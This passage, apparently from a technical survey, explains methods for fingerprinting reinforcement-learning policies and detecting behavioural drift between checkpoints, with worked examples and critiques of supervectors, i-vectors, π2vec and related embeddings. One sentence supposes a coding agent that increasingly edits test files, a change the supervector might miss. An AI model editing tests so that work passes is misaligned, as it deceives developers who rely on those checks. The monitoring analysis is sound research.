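N(s; mₖ, vₖ) is the density at point s of a Gaussian with mean mₖ and variance vₖ, and the weights wₖ add up to 1. In speech, each component roughly corresponds to a broad class of sounds. The standard way to fit a mixture is the expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm, which alternates between assigning points to components and re-estimating the components from those assignments.

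Reynolds and colleagues used 2,048 components but had only two minutes of speech from each speaker, so they started with a universal background model, a mixture fitted to many people's speech, and adjusted it towards each speaker. Components with plenty of data from the speaker moved a long way, while those for sounds the speaker never made kept the background model's values. In a check on 19 men, 24% of the components had not moved.

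To test a recording, the system computed how much more probable it was under the speaker's model than under the background model. *Support Vector Machines Using GMM Supervectors for Speaker Verification* (Campbell, Sturim and Reynolds, 2006) instead used the then-recent idea of stacking all of a model's adapted means into one long vector, called a supervector, and passed these vectors to a standard classifier. Every supervector has the same number of entries, however long the recording. Speech researchers later moved to shorter learned vectors, known as i-vectors and x-vectors.

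### From visited states to a supervector

Kanervisto and colleagues replace speakers with policies and slices of speech with states. They run every policy for the same number of episodes and fit one background mixture to the pooled states. Then they adapt the mixture to each policy.

Adapting starts with the responsibilities. The responsibility of component k for state s is the probability that s belongs to that component:

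p(k | s) = wₖ · N(s; mₖ, vₖ) / Σ wₗ · N(s; mₗ, vₗ), with the sum over all components l

Suppose two components have equal weights, variances of 1, and means of 0 and 4. A state at 1 belongs to the component at 0 with probability 0.98, while a state at 2 is equally likely to belong to either.

Adding up the responsibilities over a policy's states gives nₖ, the number of visits to component k. It needn't be a whole number. The average position of those visits is

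xₖ = (1/nₖ) · Σₜ p(k | sₜ) · sₜ

The adapted mean is a compromise between this average and the background mean:

m̂ₖ = αₖ · xₖ + (1 − αₖ) · mₖ, where αₖ = nₖ/(nₖ + r)

The constant r, called the relevance factor, is the number of visits at which the policy's own data counts as much as the background. Speech researchers call the procedure MAP (maximum a posteriori) adaptation because it treats the background as a prior belief and the policy's states as new evidence.

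If a component has a background mean of 0 and r = 16, a policy that makes 48 visits at an average position of 2 has α = 48/(48 + 16) = 0.75 and an adapted mean of 1.5. With 16 visits at the same average position, α = 0.5 and the adapted mean is 1.0. With no visits, the mean stays at 0.

Kanervisto and colleagues used r = 16 throughout, the same value as Reynolds and colleagues, who found that values from 8 to 20 worked about equally well for speech. Nobody has shown that this range suits agents. Successive states in an episode resemble each other, so 48 visits to a region may all come from one long stay and provide much less evidence than 48 separate arrivals.

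The two-legged walker's state has 24 dimensions, so with 64 components its supervector contains 64 × 24 = 1,536 numbers. The recorded states can differ from the ones the policy acts on. In *Policy Supervectors*, an earlier version of the same work, Kanervisto, Kinnunen and Hautamäki (2020) suggest adding actions and rewards to each recorded state. For an environment with images, one could first compress each image into a short code.

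### The distance between two supervectors

Fitting a separate mixture to each policy makes the policies hard to compare, because the KL divergence between two mixtures has no exact formula. Estimating it means drawing many samples from one mixture and evaluating them under the other. Kanervisto and colleagues found that this took too much computation for a run with hundreds of checkpoints.

Adapting every policy from the same background makes a shortcut possible, because component 7 of one policy corresponds to component 7 of every other. The KL divergence between two such mixtures is at most the KL divergence between their weights plus a weighted average of the divergences between matching components. If only the means were adapted, the weights are identical and their divergence is zero. Matching components also have the same variance, so the divergence between them is just the squared gap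 between their means divided by twice that variance. For policies with adapted means aₖ and bₖ, the upper bound is therefore

d(a, b) = ½ Σ wₖ · (aₖ − bₖ)²/vₖ

With more than one dimension, each component's term is a sum over the dimensions. Kanervisto and colleagues use this bound as their distance. Computing it takes one pass through two lists of numbers, which let them compare roughly 30,000 policies on one map.

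The bound squares the gaps between means, so it violates the triangle inequality and isn't a proper distance metric, although the earlier version of the paper calls it one. Suppose a single component has a variance of 1 and its adapted mean moves from 0 to 1 to 2 over three checkpoints. The two steps have distances of ½ each, which add up to 1, but the distance from the first checkpoint to the last is 2. The square root of the bound does obey the inequality, so it is safer to add up along a training run.

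### Policies that visit the same regions at different rates

The supervector contains the average position of a policy's visits to each region, but not directly the number of visits. The formulas therefore imply that two policies can behave very differently and still have a distance of zero, although no experiment in the paper isolates this case.

Policies P and Q from the fork example are such a pair. Suppose the state is a position on a line, with room A at −1, the fork at 0 and room B at 1, and each recorded position has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1. A three-component background fitted to equal amounts of data from P and Q has means of −1, 0 and 1 and weights of 0.45, 0.1 and 0.45. The places are at least ten standard deviations apart, so almost every state belongs entirely to one component.

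P visits room A nine times as often as Q does. But both policies' visits there average −1, as does the background, so both adapted means are −1 for any α. The adapted means of P and Q also match at the fork and in room B. Their supervector distance is therefore zero, apart from sampling noise, even though their total variation distance is 0.72.

The distance is also zero between a policy that always picks A and one that always picks B, even though the fork is the only place both visit. Only the always-A policy supplies data for room A's component, so adapting the component to that policy leaves its mean at −1. The always-B policy never enters room A, so it keeps the background mean, which is also −1.

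Visit rates can affect the distance through α, but this effect fades as data accumulate. Suppose the pool also contains a third policy that stays near the far wall of room A and pulls the background mean towards it. The background mean is then some distance from the place where P and Q both stand, and their adapted means move towards that place by different fractions, given by α. After ten episodes, P has about 81 visits to the room and Q has 9, so α is 0.84 for P and 0.36 for Q. The gap between their adapted means is 48% of the distance from the background mean to the place where they both stand. After 1,000 episodes, the gap is 1.5% of that distance, so collecting more data has made the two policies look more alike.

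Using fewer components can help. A background with only one covers both rooms, so its adapted mean is about −0.72 for P and 0.72 for Q, and the distance between them is about 1.14. The simplest rival method, fitting an ordinary Gaussian to each policy, also separates the two policies easily.

The earlier version of the paper contains a hint of this. Kanervisto and colleagues divided the average distance between all policies by the average distance between policies with different returns, so a low ratio meant good separation. The number of components made little difference in most environments, but in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing, the ratio doubled when they went from one or two components to 64. Lost visit rates would explain the increase, but so might other things, such as too few states per component.

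The method works better on real control tasks than on two distant rooms. A walker's joint angles change continuously and neighbouring components overlap, so a policy with a different gait will usually have a different average position inside many components. The weakness should matter most where states fall into separate clusters that many policies visit. For example, if every checkpoint of a coding agent sometimes edits the test files, an increase from 1% to 10% in the time spent on those edits could leave the supervector almost unchanged.

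### Adding the visit rates

Kanervisto and colleagues adapted only the means, because the simple KL bound requires it and speech researchers usually do the same, but they note that the weights and variances could be adapted too. The custom goes back to experiments in which Reynolds and colleagues tried every combination of weights, means and variances. Adapting the means alone gave the best overall results, and adapting the weights made performance worse over part of the range, though they did not know why.

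A plausible reason is that the weights measure how often each kind of sound occurs, which depends a lot on what the person is saying and is mostly noise for recognising a voice. But an agent's fingerprint should capture how often it visits each region, so the speech result is poor evidence for leaving the weights out.

Later speech research is also more favourable to weights. Campbell, Karam and Sturim, in *Speaker Comparison with Inner Product Discriminant Functions*, give a fuller version of the distance:

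d(a, b) = D(weights) + ½ Σ (wₖᵃ + wₖᵇ) · (aₖ − bₖ)²/vₖ

D(weights) is the KL divergence between the two policies' weights, summed in both directions. If the weights are each policy's share of visits, this term is 3.16 nats for P and Q, and the rest of the formula is zero.

Campbell and colleagues then concentrated on the part with the means, where the speakers' own weights only determine how much each gap counts. Even this helped. On a standard test from 2006, the equal error rate fell from 4.95% with fixed background weights to 3.03% with the speakers' own weights. (The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where missed matches and false matches are equally common.)

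In *Simple and Efficient Speaker Comparison using Approximate KL Divergence*, Campbell and Karam report a much smaller improvement from using the speakers' own weights, with error on a 2008 test falling from 6.11% to 5.86%. The mean-only method they compared against had a better-chosen relevance factor. With a very low factor, its error was 7.22%. Campbell and Karam explain that the speakers' own weights reduce the influence of components with little data, which a higher relevance factor also does. The speech results therefore support using the weights to control noise, but they give little evidence about whether the weights themselves are a good fingerprint.

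Removing a positive term from an upper bound can make it smaller than the quantity it is meant to bound. Campbell and Karam drop D(weights) because they want an upper bound and a KL divergence is never negative, but for P and Q this leaves zero, while the true KL divergence is about 1.58 nats. Anyone who adapts the weights for agents should keep the term.

The update rule for the weights needs care too. Kanervisto and colleagues refer readers to the rule of Reynolds and colleagues, which makes the new weight proportional to

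αₖ · nₖ/T + (1 − αₖ) · wₖ

where T is the total number of states. If a policy never visits component k, then αₖ is zero and the component keeps the whole background weight. In the fork example, the always-A policy would get a weight of 0.31 for room B after rescaling, although it never goes there. P, which spends 9% of its time in room B, would get about 0.10.

Reynolds and colleagues also mention the rule that follows from the usual MAP equations, (nₖ + r)/(T + K · r). They report that it did worse on speech, but it looks more sensible for agents. After 1,000 episodes with r = 16, it gives the always-A policy a weight of 0.0016 for room B. The KL divergence between the weights of always-A and always-B is then large but finite, at about 5.7 nats in either direction.

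An even simpler fix is to keep the visit shares, nₖ/T, alongside the supervector and compare two sets of shares by total variation. Each set is in effect a histogram whose bins come from the background model, so it has 64 bins instead of 10²⁴. The total variation between the shares for P and Q is 0.72.

### What goes into the background

A background model puts its components where the pooled data are dense. Reynolds and colleagues warn that the model will be biased towards any group of speakers that dominates the pool, and they used an hour of speech from men and an hour from women. The same applies to checkpoints, since a policy with long episodes contributes more states than one with short episodes. A single unusual checkpoint among hundreds may not get any components of its own.

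Kanervisto and colleagues pool data from every policy under study so that the background covers every state that any of them visits. This makes the policies comparable, but each fingerprint also depends on which other policies are in the pool. Adding a new checkpoint and refitting the background changes the supervectors of all the old checkpoints, even though the policies themselves haven't changed.

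For detecting new behaviour, it may be better to fit the background once and keep it fixed. The earlier checkpoint behaves like P except that it spends 1% of its time in room C. If room C is at position 3, the old background has no component there. The visits to C are all assigned to the nearest component, room B's, and over 10,000 steps they shift its adapted mean from 1 to about 1.2. With the narrow components in this example, that puts the checkpoint about 0.89 away from P.

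If the new data go into the pool and the mixture gets a component for room C, the distance falls back to roughly zero, for the same reason as with always-A and always-B. Even with the old background, the distance is a poor measure of how much the policy changed. It is 0.89 for a change that affects 1% of the agent's time, but zero for P and Q, which differ in 72% of their time.

Likelihood scoring, which speech researchers originally used, has a related problem. Where a speaker provided no data, the speaker's model is a copy of the background model, so new sounds don't affect the match score. This is reasonable for speech, since the speaker may just not have said a particular vowel before. But for agents, it means the score ignores visits to a region that earlier versions avoided, which may be the change a developer wants to catch.

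Supervectors also require all policies to run in the same environment. Reynolds and colleagues found a similar problem in speaker recognition, where error rates rose when the test call came from a different phone from the one used in training, and rose further when the type of microphone was different. To reduce the effect, they scored recordings of other people made with each type of microphone, then used the mean and spread of those scores to rescale new ones. A developer who updates a simulator or a harness could try something similar by rerunning a few old checkpoints, whose policies have not changed, and measuring how far their supervectors move.

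### The test on five control tasks

Kanervisto and colleagues tested supervectors on the training runs described earlier, three in each of five simple control environments whose states have between 3 and 24 dimensions. They trained the agents with PPO and recorded 200 trajectories from every checkpoint. They drew three samples each of 10, 25, 50 and 100 trajectories from these, then measured the distance between every pair of the 100 checkpoints in a run.

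They compared supervectors, with 64 components, against four other methods that use visited states.

| Method | Summary of a policy | Distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy supervector | 64 adapted means | Upper bound on KL | Most stable with few trajectories among the methods that ran on every task |
| Single Gaussian | One Gaussian fitted to all states | KL, summed both ways | Tracked returns, but needed many trajectories |
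| Discretisation | Histogram with ten bins per dimension | Total variation | Worked well in small environments, ran out of memory on the walker |
| Discriminator | One classifier network | Averaged density ratios | Tracked returns, but needed many trajectories |
| Trajectory encoder | Gaussian fitted to learned trajectory vectors | KL, summed both ways | Performed poorly and took four days on the walker |

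Kanervisto and colleagues measured quality in three ways. They correlated the behavioural distance with the difference in average return. They calculated the error relative to a "ground truth", which was the same method's result on one of the samples of 100 trajectories. They also measured how much the distances varied across the three samples.

Supervectors gave steadier results than the single Gaussian and the discriminator when there were few trajectories. Kanervisto and colleagues attribute this to the background model, which draws on data from all the policies. They chose 64 components because this gave the lowest error and variance overall, but the best number differed between environments. In some, one to four components gave the most stable distances.

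A fingerprint must be stable, but a stable fingerprint can still be useless. A method that gave the same wrong distances every time would score perfectly on both error and variance. The relevance factor adds some stability of this kind because it keeps every policy close to the background when there is little data, so a stable distance may partly reflect the shared background instead of the policies.

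The samples also overlap: two random sets of 100 trajectories drawn from the same 200 share about 50, so they will agree more than two independently collected sets would. This makes every method look better at the largest sample size. It matters much less at ten trajectories, where supervectors had their advantage, because two sets of that size share only half a trajectory on average.

Discretisation did well until it ran out of memory on the walker, where the program tried to store every cell of the histogram in 64 GB. Storing only the visited cells would have avoided the crash, but with 10²⁴ cells, two batches from the same policy would rarely land in the same ones, so most distances would be close to their maximum.

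The trajectory encoder was the only one of the five to account for the order of states. It is a neural network that compresses a trajectory into a vector, from which a second network tries to predict each next state. Kanervisto and colleagues think it did badly because predicting future states is difficult. They also warn that the second network can learn to predict from the previous state alone and ignore the vector, which would then contain no information about the policy.

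### Differences in return as a yardstick

Of the three measures, only the correlation with returns tests whether a distance reflects real differences between policies. Kanervisto and colleagues argue that two policies that earn different returns must behave differently, especially in these environments, where the reward depends closely on the states visited. This is a reasonable minimum requirement, since a distance that stayed near zero while returns changed a great deal would be hard to trust.

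A high correlation is less informative, because detecting differences between policies with equal returns lowers a method's correlation. If both rooms in the fork example give the same reward, a method scores higher by treating P and Q as identical. A method that measured only the difference in return would get the highest possible score.

Training runs also make the test easier than it looks. Returns tend to rise during training while behaviour moves away from its starting point, so nearly any quantity that changes steadily with training will correlate with the difference in return. Even the number of training steps between two checkpoints would probably correlate with it fairly well.

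Episode length may give supervectors a further, unintended advantage. In CartPole, the agent earns a reward of 1 for each step it keeps a pole balanced, up to 500 steps. With ten trajectories, an early checkpoint that drops the pole after 20 steps supplies 200 states, or about three per component if they are spread evenly. A fully trained one supplies 5,000, or about 78 per component. The typical value of α is then 0.16 for the early checkpoint and 0.83 for the trained one, so the early checkpoint's means stay much closer to the background. With 100 trajectories, the values are 0.66 and 0.98. Part of the distance between the two checkpoints' supervectors would therefore come from episode length, which equals the return in this environment. Drawing an equal number of states from every policy would remove this effect.

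A more convincing test would use policies whose differences are known in advance. It could include pairs that earn the same return by different routes, pairs that visit the same regions at different rates, and pairs made by running one policy twice. The two runs of the same policy should be closest together. Judging by the formulas, supervectors without adapted weights would do badly on pairs that differ only in how often they visit each region.

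### A test in novelty search

Novelty search rewards policies for behaving differently from earlier ones, so it needs a way to measure the distance between behaviours. Researchers often choose this measure by hand for each task, such as the distance between the positions where episodes end. Kanervisto and colleagues tested whether a general fingerprint could replace these hand-chosen measures.

The environment was modelled on the wall task of Pacchiano and colleagues, in which a point moves on a flat surface and earns reward for travelling upwards. An agent that gets stuck behind the wall earns only 0.65, while the best route earns 3.7 but requires moving sideways and slightly backwards first. The training algorithm was an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards those that score well. In the novelty versions, the score combined the reward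 with the distance from earlier policies, based on five episodes per policy. The supervectors had four components.

Over ten repetitions, both supervectors and single Gaussians helped the agent get round the wall. Using the final position worked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant. Kanervisto and colleagues suggest it had an advantage because moving away from earlier end points also tends to bring the agent closer to the goal.

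The experiment shows that a general summary of visited states can replace a hand-made one, at least on a flat surface with one obstacle. It gives no reason to prefer supervectors to a single Gaussian, which is simpler and needs no background model. A mixture should be more useful when one policy's states form several separate clusters, but this task is too simple to show that.

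## Learned embeddings of policies

A policy supervector for the simulated walker has 1,536 entries, many of them correlated. For example, a walker with a stiff knee has unusual joint angles in nearly every phase of its stride. Speech researchers found similar redundancy in their supervectors and used it to build embeddings, which are much shorter vectors that still place similar voices close together. Researchers have since developed several ways to learn embeddings of policies, which use different data and miss different aspects of a policy.

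### From supervectors to i-vectors

Dehak, Kenny and colleagues (2011), in *Front-End Factor Analysis for Speaker Verification*, assume that the supervector M of every recording has the form

M = m + T · w

Here m is the supervector of the background model, T is a matrix shared by all recordings, with a few hundred columns, and w is a short vector with a standard normal prior. The best estimate of w for a recording is its i-vector. Their background model had 2,048 components in 60 dimensions, so each supervector had 122,880 entries, while each i-vector had 400.

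Learning T requires no speaker labels. The procedure treats every recording as if it came from a different person, so the columns of T capture whatever makes recordings differ, including the telephone line. An earlier method had modelled the speaker and the line separately, but its line component also contained information about the speaker. Dehak and colleagues therefore represented both in one vector and then used labelled recordings to suppress the effects of the line. They compared i-vectors by the cosine of the angle between them. For men speaking English in a standard 2008 test, the equal error rate was 1.12%.

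If T has a single column t and the states are one-dimensional, the i-vector is one number:

w = [Σ nₖ · tₖ · (xₖ − mₖ)/vₖ] / [1 + Σ nₖ · tₖ²/vₖ]

The symbols n, x, m and v mean the same as for supervectors. Suppose there are two components, each with t = 1 and v = 1. A policy visits the first component nine times, at an average position 2 above the background mean, and never visits the second. Then w = 18/10 = 1.8, and the model shifts both means by 1.8, whereas MAP adaptation would leave the second mean unchanged. Shifting both means is helpful for voices, because a few vowels are good evidence about the others, but for an agent the second shift is a guess about a place it has never visited.

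Policies P and Q would still look identical, as they do with supervectors, because every term in the numerator is zero for both. A new policy can also look identical to the background if it differs from it only in ways that the columns of T don't cover.

### X-vectors

*X-Vectors* (Snyder, Garcia-Romero and colleagues, 2018) replaced the statistical model with a neural network trained to identify which of several thousand people is speaking in a short clip. Its first five layers process windows of up to 15 slices of speech. A pooling layer then takes the mean and standard deviation of their output over the whole clip, which gives 3,000 numbers however long the clip is. The next layer reduces these to 512. After training, the researchers discard the layers that identify the speaker and keep the 512 numbers as the x-vector.

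This training encourages the network to ignore anything that doesn't help tell people apart. Snyder and colleagues took advantage of this by adding copies of the recordings with music, chatter, noise or echo. On speech from videos, x-vectors and standard i-vectors had similar error rates at first, 9.4% and 9.3%. Adding the noisy copies lowered the rates to 6.0% and 8.0%, and adding speech from 1,191 celebrities lowered them further, to 4.2% and 7.5%.

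It is unclear whether anyone has extended policy supervectors by fitting an i-vector model to the states that agents visit. The closest application of the later, supervised approach is a study of human chess players.

### Identifying chess players from their moves

In *Detecting Individual Decision-Making Style*, McIlroy-Young, Wang and colleagues (2022) trained a network to recognise chess players from their games. The network converts the board positions before and after each move into 320 numbers. A transformer, which can relate any move in a sequence to any other, then combines these into a 512-number vector for the game. A player's vector is the average of their game vectors.

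The loss function comes from speaker verification, where it goes by the name of generalised end-to-end loss. Each training batch contains 20 games from each of 40 players. The program calculates a similarity S between every game and every player, which is a rescaled cosine between the game's vector and the average of the player's game vectors. It leaves a game out of its own player's average, since otherwise the game would partly match itself. The loss for one game is

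L = −S(own player) + ln Σ exp S(k), over all 40 players k

so it falls as the game moves closer to its own player's average and away from everyone else's.

The training data were 63.7 million fast chess games by 16,181 amateurs on the website Lichess. In the main test, the network received 100 unlabelled games by one player and had to identify that player among 2,844 candidates, with 100 known games for each. It received only the moves from move 15 onwards, to exclude memorised openings. It identified 86% of the 578 players who were not in the training data and 85% of those who were. With complete games, it identified 98% of the 578. In a separate group of 400 players, it identified 95%, compared with 55% for an earlier method that trained a separate model to predict each player's moves.

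Openings still matter more than the main test suggests. A simple count of each player's first five moves identified 93% of the new players when complete games were available. When McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained a network only on moves from move 15 onwards, it identified 39% of 232 players, while the main network identified 99%. They also split each player's games as White by whether the player opened with the king's pawn or the queen's pawn. The average embeddings of the two groups were about as far apart as those of two different players. An agent that changed only its usual first step might therefore look like a new agent.

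To adapt this method to checkpoints, a developer would have to decide what counts as one individual. If all the checkpoints of a training run share a label, the network is trained to ignore whatever changes during the run, which is what a developer looking for drift needs to see. If each checkpoint has its own label, the network has to separate neighbouring checkpoints that may behave identically. The method would probably also need many individuals. A network that McIlroy-Young and colleagues trained on only 400 players was worse at recognising those players than their network trained on 16,181.

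### Trajectory encoders and the empty embedding

Labels are unnecessary if the network's task is to reconstruct what an agent did. The trajectory encoder that Kanervisto and colleagues tested is a variational autoencoder. For each trajectory τ, the encoder outputs a distribution q(z | τ) over a short vector z, and the decoder predicts the trajectory from a sample of z. When the decoder also sees the previous state, the loss is

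L = −E[Σ ln p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, z)] + KL(q(z | τ) ‖ N(0, I))

The first term measures the prediction error, and the second penalises z for carrying information about the trajectory. On average, the penalty is at least as large as the amount of information z carries. The fork example shows when the penalty is likely to leave z unused.

In a pool with equal numbers of episodes from P and Q, a decoder given the previous state can predict everything except which room the agent picks at the fork, and that choice carries 1 bit of information. Storing the choice in z reduces prediction error by 1 bit but adds at least 1 bit of penalty, so it doesn't lower the total loss. The embedding can therefore end up carrying no information even though P and Q behave very differently.

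The encoder does better with the agent that stays in its room and the agent that switches at every step. A decoder given only the previous state loses 1 bit on each of the eight moves after the agent enters its first room. Storing the agent's habit in z takes about 1 bit and saves eight. A trajectory encoder should therefore be good at capturing habits that recur throughout an episode and poor at capturing a single decision with long consequences. Even the advantage for recurring habits shrinks when the decoder is given all the previous states, because it can infer the habit after one move.

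### Successor features from old logs

All the methods so far need a record of the new policy in action, which is expensive when the agent is a physical robot. *π2vec* (Scarpellini, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023) builds a vector without running the policy in its environment. It needs stored trajectories from other agents or people, a pretrained network φ that turns a camera image into a list of features, and a way to compute the new policy's action in any stored state.

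The vector consists of successor features, which are the discounted sum of the features the agent would encounter from a given state onwards:

ψ(s) = E[φ(s₀) + γ · φ(s₁) + γ² · φ(s₂) + …], starting from s₀ = s

If φ marks which state the agent is in, then (1 − γ) · ψ at the starting state is the discounted state-visitation distribution. With other features, (1 − γ) · ψ is the average of φ under that distribution. Averaging loses some information. For example, if the only feature is position on a line, an agent that stays at 0 has the same vector as one that spends half its time at −1 and half at 1.

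To learn ψ from old logs, the method uses the fact that successive values must be consistent:

ψ(s, a) = φ + γ · E[ψ(s′, a′)]

The states s and s′ and the action a come from the log, φ describes the logged transition, and a′ is the action the new policy would take in s′. Scarpellini and colleagues train a separate network for every policy, for 50,000 or 100,000 steps, until the two sides roughly match. They then average ψ over a fixed set of logged states to get one vector per policy.

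The choice of these states affects the result. In the discounted fork example, P and Q differ only in what they do at the fork. If one tenth of the logged states are the fork, averaging over all the logged states reduces the total variation between P and Q from 0.72 to 0.072, because both policies stay put in the other states. Using only starting states avoids this. When Scarpellini and colleagues tried that on a simulated assembly task, the vectors from one of the encoders still predicted returns fairly well.

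The main test of π2vec used linear regression on its vectors to predict the returns of held-out policies. The baseline was a vector of the actions each policy would take in a fixed set of states. On a real robot inserting a gear, the rank correlation between predicted and actual returns was 0.62 for π2vec with features from CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and −0.55 for the action vector. On a real block-stacking task, the action vector scored 0.79, and π2vec scored from 0.03 to 0.78 depending on the image features. In a simulated kitchen, the action vector scored 0.33, and π2vec scored 0.02 with CLIP and 0.59 with the best features for each task. So the paper's claim of a consistent improvement over action vectors holds only with the right features, and each comparison involved just 12 to 18 policies.

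A smaller test used checkpoints from late in training. Regression on the checkpoints of three policies predicted the ranking of a fourth policy's checkpoints with a correlation of 0.19 ± 0.36, which is compatible with no predictive power. With the action vector, the correlation was −0.19.

π2vec succeeded most clearly with six policies that acted at random on an assembly task. These should look alike, since none accomplishes anything. The average distance between them was 0.39 times that between six trained policies when measured with action vectors, and 0.03 times with π2vec. Replacing π2vec's pretrained image features with features from an untrained network raised this to 0.11, so most of the improvement over action vectors seems to come from predicting future states.

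### Coordinates for every possible policy

The embeddings above all depend on a collection of example policies or trajectories. Agarwal, Sikchi and colleagues (2024), in *Proto Successor Measure*, start instead from the rule that the flows in an occupancy measure must balance. This rule is a set of linear equations, so all its solutions have the form

μ = Φ · w + b

The columns of Φ and the vector b depend on the environment and its starting distribution, but not on the policy, so each policy can be represented by a list of coordinates w. The only other requirement is that no entry of μ be negative. A similar result holds for successor measures, which describe where an agent goes from each possible starting point. In that case, Φ and b don't depend on the starting distribution either.

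Agarwal and colleagues work through a process with two states and two actions, which can represent rooms A and B with the actions "stay" and "leave". Let w₁ be the share of time the agent spends in A choosing to stay, and w₂ the share in B choosing to stay. If the agent starts in A and γ = 0.9, the flow equations determine the rest:

μ(A, leave) = (1 − w₁ − 0.9 · w₂)/1.9

μ(B, leave) = (0.9 − 0.9 · w₁ − w₂)/1.9

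An agent that always stays has coordinates (1, 0). One that always leaves has coordinates (0, 0) and spends 53% of its time in room A and 47% in room B. Any other policy in these two rooms also has exact coordinates, even if nobody has seen it before.

This guarantee requires the full basis, which has as many columns as the number of states times one less than the number of actions, or 75 for a grid with 25 cells and four moves. Large environments have far too many states for this, so Agarwal and colleagues learn an approximate basis from logged interactions, without rewards. Their aim is to find a good policy for a new reward quickly. Using w as a fingerprint would take some care, because rescaling a column of Φ changes the distances between coordinates but not the behaviour they represent. Comparing the reconstructed occupancy measures would be safer.

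### Compressing the policy network itself

Two papers from 2026 learn a behavioural vector from the policy's weights. *Unsupervised Behavioral Compression* does this to speed up training, since searching a space with a few dimensions is easier than adjusting more than a thousand weights. It builds on *From Parameters to Behaviors* (2025), which trained an autoencoder to compress a policy's weights and reconstruct a policy that takes similar actions. The newer method tries to reproduce the states the original policy visits.

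The researchers first generated 50,000 networks with random weights for each of three simulated environments: a car in a valley, a two-jointed arm and a one-legged hopper. They scored every policy by

H(dᵢ) + KL(dᵢ ‖ d̄)

where H is the entropy of the policy's state distribution dᵢ, a measure of how widely it spreads, and d̄ is the average distribution of the whole population. They kept the top 5%. Their autoencoder then squeezed between 1,218 and 1,638 weights into at most eight numbers.

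The training loss compares the states visited by a batch of original policies, taken together, with those visited by their reconstructions. It reweights old trajectories by how likely the reconstructed policies are to produce them, so training doesn't require new episodes. But matching a whole batch doesn't guarantee that any single policy keeps its own behaviour. If P and Q were a batch, the loss would be zero if both were reconstructed as a policy that picks each room half the time, or if their reconstructions were swapped. The researchers found that the reconstructions tended to collapse into one average policy, and used batches of only five to prevent this. The loss is therefore a weak basis for a fingerprint, though it may suit a search for good policies.

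The compressed version worked well as a search space. The researchers defined four tasks in each environment and compared the search with standard training algorithms over ten runs. Performance was broadly similar in the two easier environments. In the hopper environment, the older action-based compression failed, while the new one remained competitive with standard training. On the backward-hopping task, searching the new one produced policies that beat every policy in the compressed collection.

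Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Policy Abstraction Theory and Representation Learning Approach*, ask which policies should share a vector. They consider three rules, which treat two policies as the same if, in every state, they have the same action probabilities, the same next-state probabilities, or the same expected return. If rewards depend only on the state, policies that match under one rule also match under the later ones. Upworld, a small test environment, has 19,683 deterministic policies, which form 8,748 groups under the next-state rule and 161 under the expected-return rule. Nchain, another test environment, has the same number of policies, which form 81 groups under the next-state rule and 63 under the expected-return rule.

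To turn a rule into an embedding, Zhang and colleagues first measure the distance d between pairs of policies with MMD, applied to samples of actions, transitions or returns. They then train an encoder f to reproduce these distances:

L = (‖f(π) − f(π′)‖ − η · d(π, π′))²

where η is a scaling constant. The encoder reads the weights one layer at a time and averages over the units in each layer. This removes only part of the problem with reordered hidden units, because reordering them also rearranges the inputs to the next layer, and the encoder is sensitive to that order.

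On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, ordinary PPO reached an average return of 2,621. Giving the embeddings to the part of PPO that predicts returns raised this to 3,341, 3,750 and 3,935 for embeddings based on actions, transitions and returns, respectively. The return-based version scored highest on five of the six tasks, though its lead over the transition-based one was often smaller than the variation between trials. It would be a poor fingerprint, however, because it is designed to merge policies that earn the same return in different ways. In Upworld, this would combine an average of 54 groups of policies with distinct effects into one.

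### Giving a vector to an unfamiliar policy

Developers monitoring a training run will often want to embed a policy that behaves unlike any earlier one. The methods differ in what they require to embed such a policy and in how reliable the resulting embedding is.

| Method | Data needed | Order of events | Embedding a new policy | If its behaviour is unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-vector | Visited states | Lost | One calculation | Unmodelled differences disappear |
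| Chess network | Games from thousands of labelled players | Kept within a game | One pass per game | Less accurate |
| Trajectory encoder | Trajectories | Kept within an episode, if z is not empty | One pass per trajectory | No guarantee |
| π2vec | Old logs, image features, access to the policy's actions | Lost | Train a new network | Unreliable where the logs have no similar states |
| Proto Successor Measure | Logged states and actions | Lost | Solve for the coordinates | Exact with a full basis |
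| Weight encoders | Weights and sample trajectories of many policies | Mostly lost | One pass over the weights | No guarantee, and the network must have the same architecture |

There is some direct evidence that the choice of logs matters for π2vec. On a set of simulated manipulation tasks, Scarpellini and colleagues replaced human demonstrations with trajectories from a trained policy, whose states were probably closer to those the tested policies would reach. With one version of the CLIP features, the correlation with actual returns rose from 0.29 to 0.47.

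McIlroy-Young and colleagues also tested their amateur-trained chess network on some of the highest-ranked players online, including people far stronger than anyone in the training data. Using only moves from move 15 onwards, it identified 31% of 408 new players among 2,157 candidates. Adding 2,844 amateurs to the candidates barely changed this, so the network rarely confused experts with amateurs, though it was much worse at telling experts apart. With complete games, it identified 55% of the experts, while the simple count of opening moves identified 65%. The learned embedding had easily beaten that count on amateurs, so a simple histogram is worth keeping alongside it when a new policy may be unlike those in the training data.

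## Detecting behavioural drift between checkpoints

A developer can use a distance between policies to measure how far a policy moves over a training run. But the measurements are hard to interpret until the developer knows how much of the apparent movement is sampling noise.

### A training run as a path

Every checkpoint has a state-visitation distribution, so a training run traces a path through the space of these distributions. The distance between consecutive checkpoints is the length of one step, and the step lengths add up to the length of the path. A developer can also track each checkpoint's distance from a fixed reference, such as the last reviewed version.

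Suppose four successive checkpoints in the fork example pick room A with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.9. The rooms are two steps apart and the agent spends nine tenths of its time in them, so the Wasserstein distance between two checkpoints is 1.8 times the difference in probability. The distances between successive checkpoints are 0.72, 0.36 and 1.08, which add up to 2.16. The direct distance from the first checkpoint to the last is 1.44, which is shorter because the probability of picking room A fell between the second and third checkpoints.

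The total length depends on how often the engineers save a checkpoint. If they had skipped the second checkpoint, the total would be 1.44 and the detour would not show. Lengths are therefore comparable only between runs with the same checkpoint spacing.

Nkhumise and colleagues define two ratios on such paths, using the Wasserstein distance between state-action occupancy measures. The Effort of Sequential Learning (ESL) is the total length divided by the direct distance:

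ESL = Σ W₁(μₖ, μₖ₊₁) / W₁(μ₀, μ*), with k = 0, …, N − 1

Here μ₀ belongs to the initial policy and μ* to the final one, after N updates. An ESL of 1 means that the run took the shortest route. The Optimal Movement Ratio (OMR) is the share of the total length that brought the policy closer to its destination:

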